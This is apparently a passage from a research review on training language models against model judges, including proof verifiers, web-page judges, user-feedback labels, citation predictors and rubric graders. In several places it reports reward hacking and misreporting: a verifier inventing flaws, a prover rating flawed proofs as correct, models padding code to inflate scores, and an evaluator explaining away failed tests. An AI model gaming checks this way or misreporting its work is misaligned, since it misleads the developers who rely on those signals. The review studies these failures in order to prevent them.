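Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team then trained a verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict its score. The closer the prediction was to the mathematicians' score, the larger the verifier's reward. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so the team trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. With this check included in the reward, the average rating of the verifier's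 critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate.

The model that wrote the proofs had the opposite fault and tended to rate its own work as correct. Its reward therefore gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the model's self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect earns nothing. The same proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws, and a correct proof earns 1 if the model rates it as correct.

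As the proofs became harder to grade, the team automated the experts' work too. They ran the verifier on each proof many times and kept the lowest score if enough separate checks confirmed the flaws behind it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

Experts graded the finished model's proofs for the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and gave them 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. The model wrote and revised many proofs for each problem, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. This is better evidence than most work on judged rewards provides, because people, rather than another model, graded the final proofs.

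### Trying the product and watching its users

*The Verification Horizon* describes two ways to base a judgment on what happens when someone uses the work. In the first, which is for web pages, a judge plans a series of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judge grades the recording against a checklist. When the Qwen team's earlier judges saw only code and screenshots, models in training wrote more and more code, which inflated their scores. With the newer judge, code length stayed stable.

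The team used this judge to choose the best of four attempts at each task and trained a model on the chosen attempts. The model's score in human evaluations of web pages rose from 78 to 84, and its score on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The judge plans every action before it sees how the page responds, so it can miss faults that only an unplanned action would reveal.

The second source is users' reactions. The team collected conversations in which its company's senior engineers used a coding assistant for their daily work, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of these replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people seldom praise work that simply succeeds. Training raised the probability of work that drew positive replies and lowered the probability of work that drew negative ones.

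The resulting model scored 28.1% on an internal programming benchmark and 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained to imitate the same conversations scored 14.8% and 54.2%. Simply discarding the work that users had rejected produced a worse model than imitating all of it, so even the rejected work contained something useful.

Users know their own intent better than any outside judge, but they can react only to what they notice. An engineer who overlooks a security hole will move on to the next request, and the labelling model will find nothing to mark as negative. The labelling model may also misread a terse reply.

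### When the outcome comes late or never

A user can often tell within minutes whether a bug is gone, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, and nobody finds out what the alternatives would have yielded. Models did badly on METR's tests of judgment, which involve some of the same difficulty.

One way around the delay is to learn from past outcomes. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained a judge to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The best judge was right on 82.7% of test pairs, and on 83.1% of pairs published after its training period. They then trained a model to propose research ideas, using a smaller version of the judge to compare the model's ideas in pairs and rewarding each idea by how often it won. Three leading models picked the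 trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time.

The first result is solid evidence that a model can learn to predict citations. The second is less impressive than it looks, because the citation data added only 8.5 points to the win rate. Training with a judge that had never learned from citations already gave 73.0%. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Citations also favour fashionable topics and can miss a paper whose importance emerges late, and a model trained on them will learn the same biases.

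A forecast can also substitute for an automatic check. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes AI research experiments and another predicts how much each would help, because running them all would cost too much. The first model can score higher by finding experiments that the second overrates. But researchers can correct a forecast, unlike a judgment of taste, by running a few of the experiments and comparing the results with the predictions.

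The more ambitious proposal is to split the work into parts that someone can check now. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics drawn from published papers to grade research plans. The criteria can include whether a plan has a control group, fits the budget and deals with an obvious objection. A plan could meet all of these criteria and still pursue a question that isn't worth asking, because the value of the question isn't a property of any single part.

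Splitting also forces someone to decide how much each part matters. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade, instead of adding up fixed weights. The Qwen team also prefers an overall grade for large programs that an agent writes from scratch. Its evaluator turns the description into a checklist, inspects the program, and reports both the share of items passed and an overall score. But in the team's own data, the overall score agreed better with the original projects' tests under two of five versions of the evaluator's instructions, and the checklist agreed better under the other three.

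The evaluator's mistakes included grading code without running it, fixing bugs before grading, and explaining away failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even longer instructions lowered it to 59.6%.

### Does the judge set the ceiling?

Optimists think developers can make most tasks checkable with enough effort. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that dividing quality into criteria makes it possible to verify work that has no automatic check. The proof results and the human ratings of Qwen's web pages are the best evidence for this view, because people confirmed the gains in both cases.

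Sceptics reply that a model can't become better than its judge can recognise. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states this as a hard limit, but its own simulation shows a weaker one. When a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picks the best of many attempts, the improvement is half what a perfect judge would give, and more attempts still help. This assumes the correlation stays the same, but training can weaken it. Zhou's judge at first accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but only 6 points more often after training.

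Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school arithmetic in 12 combinations of model and judge. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, while the judges accepted more and more answers. Weaker judges were generally fooled more. But even training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by only 5.4 points and gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the experiment could show little benefit from any judge.

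Zhou's remedy also fits the sceptical view. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%. This works on problems the judge can solve, and only where there is one right answer.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments, two tasks with no automatic check. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. Compared with training on the expert's scores, training against a grader no stronger than the model itself produced only 8% as much improvement for stories and 39% as much for research plans. When the researchers kept retraining the grader on new written feedback from the expert, the models improved as much as they did when trained on the expert's scores, with a third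 as many expert reviews for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

Improving a weak judge can therefore raise the limit it places on the model, and an expert's time can go much further than it would if the expert graded every attempt. But the improvement came from a better judge, and that judge's scores were also used to measure success. If the expert had bad taste in stories, the model would have learned it too. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical tasks, asks people for new labels when the judge's scores keep rising but performance on human-annotated tasks does not.

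DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence that a judge can keep improving without human labels, since its last training rounds used none. That worked because confirming a flaw in a proof is easier than finding it, so repeated checks can produce labels more reliable than any single verdict. But if a judge rates a story as dull or a research direction as unpromising, no one can confirm the rating by rereading a line, and running the same judge 64 times may only measure how consistent its ratings are.
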